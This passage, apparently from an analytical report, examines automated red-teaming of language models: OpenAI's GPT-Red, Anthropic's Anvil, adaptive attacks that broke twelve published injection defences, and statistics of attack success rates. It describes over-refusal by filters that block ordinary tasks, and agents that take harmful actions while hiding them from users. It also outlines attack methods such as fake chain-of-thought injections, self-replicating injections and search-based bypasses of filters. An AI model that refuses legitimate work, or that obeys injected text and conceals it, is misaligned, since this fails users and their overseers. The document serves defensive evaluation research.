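| Replica of the human competition | All of GPT-Red's attempts, with practice on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% |
| Fake chain-of-thought | Saved attacks from an attacker that specialised in them | 4.1% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Attacks that had succeeded before | 11% to just under 50% |

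OpenAI states the last result the other way round, as robustness of between just over 50% and 89%. All the human-written attacks from the competition failed against GPT-5.6, though the judge wrongly marked one as a success.

The choice of attacks explains much of the range. The 0.05% and 4% figures are averages over every attempt GPT-Red made, including the weak ones. For the held-out attacks, the researchers first measured how often each attack worked against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. If ten attacks in a thousand work half the time and the rest never work, the success rate against the same model is 0.5% over all thousand attacks and 50% over the best ten.

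The tests also differ in how closely they resemble GPT-5.6's training data. The researchers kept one whole dataset for each main activity, such as web search, out of training, along with all attacks on coding agents. A model that had only memorised the kinds of injection in its training data should do badly on these held-out tests. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, so it had learned something more general, but that result still allows for many failures.

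Direct injections are probably easier to resist, too. The defender can tell from the label on a message that a user is trying to override the developer. With indirect injections, the defender has to use the information in a web page or file while ignoring any instructions in it, and a clever attack can make the two hard to separate.

The researchers say that some of the remaining failures come from the tests themselves, because ambiguous tasks and scoring errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible for any model. They also ran the competition replica without the protections that surround a model in OpenAI's products, so that figure should overstate the risk in those products. But an attacker who keeps trying can have a high chance of success even when the average success rate per attempt is low.

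The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports another comparison from the team's interviews with MIT Technology Review. More than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against an older GPT-5 model, but fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 result fits the range for held-out attacks and gives a better idea of the danger from a skilled attacker than the 0.05% figure does.

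OpenAI hasn't isolated how much GPT-Red contributed to its models' improved robustness. Robustness to fake chain-of-thought attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, but many other things changed between those models. The cleanest test would be to train a second copy of GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks and compare the two, which would be very expensive. Still, such a large change on one kind of attack is hard to explain by general progress alone.

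It is also unclear when this kind of training began. The paper says OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, while the announcement says since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.1 came earlier on either account, so comparisons with it are unaffected, but GPT-5.2 is a valid "before" model only if the announcement is right.

KataGo's defences failed against newly trained attackers, which suggests that a harder test for GPT-5.6 would be to train a new attacker against it. The published results include no such test. In the competition replica, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adjust its attacks, which is more demanding than replaying old attacks, but the newest model it had trained against was GPT-5.5. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers against its newer models and use them on the next generation, so it should eventually learn how many weaknesses GPT-Red missed.

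### Over-refusal and gaps in coverage

OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and general ability and found its normal capabilities unaffected. It gives no figures for these tests, though it reports detailed results on robustness.

The claim has some support. The defenders in GPT-Red's training earned a reward only if they completed their tasks, and in several published examples GPT-5.6 detects the injection and continues with the user's request instead of following it. But Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO also rewarded their defenders for helping with harmless requests, and most of those defenders still refused more of them after training. The size of any such effect would matter to a developer deciding whether to rely on GPT-5.6.

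GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks than on text injections. The published measurements of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red cover only prompt injection, so they don't show how well the model resists a user who spends an hour coaxing it to give dangerous instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), OpenAI says human testers will keep covering long conversations and images.

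### Keeping the attacker private

OpenAI will not release GPT-Red. It keeps the attacker separate from the models it sells, so customers get a model trained to resist attacks without getting the attacker. Self-RedTeam can't separate the two because it uses a single network for both attack and defence.

OpenAI has published the general method, and a rival or a criminal could try to copy it. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do", and the amount of computing required supports that claim for now. Secrecy makes the attacker harder to copy, but it is less effective at preventing others from finding the same attacks. Another research group independently discovered fake chain-of-thought attacks at about the same time.

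Secrecy also prevents outsiders from running GPT-Red against other companies' models or checking OpenAI's figures. They can still test GPT-5.6 with their own attackers, but this would not show whether GPT-Red is as strong as OpenAI says.

MIT Technology Review described GPT-Red as a "sparring partner" for OpenAI's other models, in a passage that OODA Loop's *Meet GPT-Red* reproduces. Dylan Hunn, another of its creators, told the magazine that GPT-Red is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" compared with a human tester. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the results very promising but expected human expertise to remain very important. Her view fits the footnote in OpenAI's paper, since people still choose the goals, tasks and places where an attack can go, and GPT-Red searches within those choices.

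### Self-replicating injections and GPT-6

In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 against automated attacks, OpenAI's researchers gave an attacker the additional goal of making the defender repeat an injection somewhere others could read it. The attacker succeeded, and OpenAI published the finding on 25 September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Riley Cross, 2026) describes cases in which agents copied an injection into an outgoing email or a file. Another agent that read the copy might then copy it again, much as a computer worm spreads.

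OpenAI saw this only in simulation, and its examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. The company now includes self-replication among the goals for training future models. Cross also reports that outside commentators think training won't be enough and businesses should limit which agents can send messages or change files.

The email and file attacks came from a GPT-Red-style attacker built on GPT-5.4-mini, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). A more complicated attack, which led an agent through a series of Slack messages, came from a general-purpose model, GPT-5.5, running in Codex.

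In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injections and 97.13% robust to indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one direct injection in 10,000 succeeded, and about one indirect injection in 35. GPT-5.6 had shown a similar gap. The two models' scores can't be compared directly unless the tests used the same attacks, but indirect injection is clearly still harder to defend against, and it is the kind that matters most for agents working with other people's documents.

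### Anthropic's Anvil

Anthropic has automated the same kind of work with Anvil, a system that uses the company's model Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards (Skye and Eam, 2026, *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*). Anthropic presented Anvil in full on 13 November, but some of its results had come out in October, when Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported that an automated system had found weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers within 48 hours.

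智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports Anvil's results in three areas. In biosecurity, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 test combinations and matched them in the other. In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In information security, it needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

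Such comparisons can take a lot of human work. In one bounty programme for a biosecurity classifier, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

Anvil covers jailbreaks, where GPT-Red has had less training, so the results don't show which system is better. Neither account of Anvil describes a separate attacker trained by reinforcement learning. If Claude achieved these results through search alone, that would fit OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, without attack training, became a much stronger attacker once it could practise on its target. The reason to train a dedicated attacker would then be to find the attacks that such a model still misses, like those in the harder tasks where GPT-5.5 stalled and GPT-Red did not.

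## What an attack success rate does and does not show

The success rate of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 ranged from 0.05% to almost 50%, depending on the test. These figures can all be correct. An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, and testers differ in what they count as a try, how many tries they allow, what they tell the attacker and how they decide whether an attack worked. Any of these choices can change the rate more than a real change in the target does.

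### Attempts and scenarios

A per-attempt rate is the share of single attacks that succeed, while a per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. In a public competition described below, people succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of their attempts, but at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The per-attempt rate depends partly on how many weak attacks people tried, because those attacks lower it. The per-scenario rate can't fall as people make more attempts on the same scenarios.

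If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 0.05% of attempts (p = 0.0005), an attacker who makes 2,000 independent attempts (n = 2,000) has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts are seldom independent, because most targets are weaker in some scenarios than in others. Suppose a target fails 5% of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never fails in the other 99. The average attack success rate is 0.05%. An attacker that picks a scenario at random for each of 2,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, but one that spends all 2,000 on a single random scenario has only a 1% chance. An attacker that learns from its failures gets better and can reuse an attack that works, so its early success rate understates its later rate.

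The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been 38% and 99%. The measured rates are lower probably because some of the scenarios resist nearly every injection in Gray Swan's collection.

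The attack success rate depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Comparisons between attack methods often use success rates that were measured differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The new method generated 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one generated a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison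 doesn't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's wording very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. Some of the requests were hardly harmful. The researchers judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of ten requests in a category on political activities.

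### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures, so it flags 90 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures. Only 90 of the 288 flagged attempts, about 31%, are real successes, and the measured success rate is 2.9% instead of 1%.

In general, if a is the true rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

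m = t·a + f·(1 − a)

A tester who knows t and f can solve this for the true rate:

a = (m − f) / (t − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1%. But when successes are rare, a small error in f can change the result a lot. If f were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of 0.43%.

A judge's error rates can also differ between target models, so its overall accuracy isn't enough to justify comparing their measured rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both truly fail half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. It raises more false alarms on one model and misses more failures on the other, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

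Training an attacker against the judge makes this worse. In the example, more than two-thirds of the rewards go to attempts that only look successful, so from the first round the attacker learns mostly from the judge's mistakes. As it repeats whatever fooled the judge, f rises. If f reaches 20% while true successes stay at 1%, the measured rate climbs to 20.7% and only about 4% of flagged cases are real successes. A tester who still corrects the measured rate using the old f of 2% would conclude that the true success rate is 21%.

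Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a case of this in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacker was supposed to make a model output a chosen phrase, and its score depended on how probable the model found that phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text. This raised the score regardless of how good the defence was, because language models tend to continue repetitions. The researchers checked every success by hand to keep such cases out of their results. It takes less work to have people label a random sample of the trained attacker's attempts, including some that the judge did not flag, and to calculate t and f from those labels.

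### What a failed search proves

One verified success proves that a weakness exists. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

If n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the attacker's success rate is below about 3/n, or 0.03% after 10,000 attempts. This limit applies only to the inputs that this attacker writes, in the proportions in which it writes them. It also assumes that neither the attacker nor the target changed during the test. If the attacker revises its attacks as it goes, the tester would have to freeze it and draw new attempts to use this limit.

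The limit carries over to a second attacker only if the two behave alike. Let M be the largest ratio, across all inputs, of the second attacker's probability of sending an input to the first attacker's. The second attacker's success rate is then at most M times the first's. If M is 10, the limit of 0.03% becomes 0.3%, which is still useful. But if the second attacker always sends the same message, one that the first would send once in a trillion attempts, then M is a trillion and the limit is far above 100%, which makes it useless. A claim about all inputs has to cover every attacker of this kind, so no number of failed attempts can support it. The importance weights used in the driving tests have the same limitation.

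Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much that failure shows depends on how hard the tester tried. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute has cautioned that low-budget tests can understate what models can do in cyberattacks, and that nobody should interpret a result without knowing its computing budget. Likewise, a low-budget attack on a model can understate how vulnerable the model is, and its success rate should not be interpreted without knowing the budget. Running the same search with the same budget against an undefended target also helps, because if the search fails there too, the attacker is probably just weak.

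### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Many developers test a defence with a fixed collection of known attacks. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it measures resistance to attacks that the developer could have prepared for. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when CAISI developed new attacks for the upgraded model. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, saw a similar contrast in newer models. Fixed tricks such as codes and role-play succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts per model, and nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after a refusal.

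Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made the most systematic test. They took 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero, and picked an attack suited to each. The defences were of four kinds:

- additions to the prompt that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request;
- training on known attacks;
- separate filters that look for injections;
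- hidden checks, such as whether the model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text.

Reinforcement learning broke at least one defence of every kind except filters, which the researchers didn't test it on. Their attacker wrote an attack, received the reply and a score, and revised the attack over five rounds. It ran 32 separate sessions for each task, and GRPO then updated its network. Against RPO, which adds an optimised text to the prompt, it succeeded on 98% of harmful requests. It succeeded on all of them against circuit breakers, which had stopped nearly all the "Do Anything Now" prompts in the comparison with AdvGame. It also succeeded every time against StruQ, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, and got past Data Sentinel's secret-key check. The attacker's score used the target's probabilities for particular words, which users of a closed model usually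 can't see.

For most of the other defences, the researchers used an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attacks. The table covers 80 scenarios in which an agent reads an injection while using tools. The fixed test used one standard attack, and the search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completes |
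|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
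| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. If a developer had added any of these defences to that model and reported a success rate of zero, the figure would have been accurate, but it would not have been evidence that the defence worked.

Some of the defences do seem to help a little. Nasr and colleagues write that changes to the prompt add no robustness, but spotlighting cut the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger budget would raise the lower figures. The two filters with the lowest success rates on the fixed attack also stopped Gemini from completing almost half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do. (The Protect AI results leave out some scenarios, so the rise from 75% to 81% doesn't show that the filter did harm.)

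An attack's success rate also depends on what information the attacker has. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked and in 95% with it.

These results can't be used to rank the defences, because the attacks and tests differed. The researchers also left out systems that set an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. The design of those systems would have blocked most of the injections, though they suit fewer tasks. The evidence is strongest against trusting a low success rate measured on old attacks.

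People as a group still did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But the group included hundreds of people, and the search was run only once. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one did better than the search, at 75%, and two did worse.

The human results also show that per-attempt rates can be unreliable. People succeeded in 9.3% of their attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and in 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter. A filter that only removes suspicious text is very unlikely to make a model easier to fool. The difference probably arose because different people attacked the two versions, or because people had more practice by the time they attacked the filtered one.

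### A public competition on prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger contest, which Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government institutes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. Each scenario started partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and participants wrote the text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation did not influence which models people attacked.

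In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked that the agent's final reply did not reveal the attack. Hiding the attack matters because users often read only that reply.

This second condition lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also met the conditions in only about half of those cases, so its official rate is 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and only about a quarter of its harmful actions passed the second judge. An owner whose files an agent has deleted may not care whether the agent mentioned it, and for that owner the official rates understate how often attacks succeed.

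An attack success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% across all attempts but 12.8% across those that participants chose to submit.

Every model failed at least some of the time, and the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of attacks. One participant presented the task as a simulation with its own controls, and produced 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on a science test was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

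Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. A developer can therefore get a low success rate on "held-out" attacks by taking them from a contest against weaker models. Attacks also often failed when replayed on the same model they had worked on before, and the competition ran each attempt only once, so some of its successes and failures were due to chance.

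The researchers call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, because real attackers usually know less about the task. That is a reasonable guess about everyday attacks, but it isn't a mathematical bound, because a better attacker with the same information could succeed more often. The researchers also switched off the providers' filters and ran most of the models without their reasoning mode, so the rates don't describe finished products.

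*CAISI's Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that red-teaming contests are useful because people keep adapting to new models, while a fixed benchmark cannot. Gray Swan has continued the contests, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

### What a credible report should state

Official guidance does not yet cover this kind of testing. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), institutes from nine countries and the European Union advise testers to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, but they expressly exclude red teaming from the guide. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that is also limited to automated benchmarks, with guidelines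 for other kinds of test to follow. An international technical specification on red teaming, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, has been in preparation since April 2025.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, sets out eight phases from planning to repair in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) and asks for findings that others can reproduce. UK AISI recommends that developers explain in writing why their evidence is sufficient and let outsiders criticise the explanation.

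Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they are measuring before they compare any rates, and to report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method. Together with the results above, this suggests that a report should state at least five things:

1. The threat model, including what the attacker knew about the defence and exactly what counted as success.
2. The budget, in attempts per scenario and in computing time. Success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts are more useful than any one of them, and readers need both the per-attempt and the per-scenario figures.
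3. The judge's rates of false alarms and missed successes, measured by people on the attacks from this test and not only on older data.
4. Results from attackers that played no part in training the defender, including at least one that its developers trained or adapted against the finished version. If the report also uses saved attacks, it should name the models they originally beat.
5. Over-refusal and performance on ordinary tasks, measured on the same version of the model and with the same safeguards switched on. Without these figures, a filter that blocks half of the user's work can look like a success.
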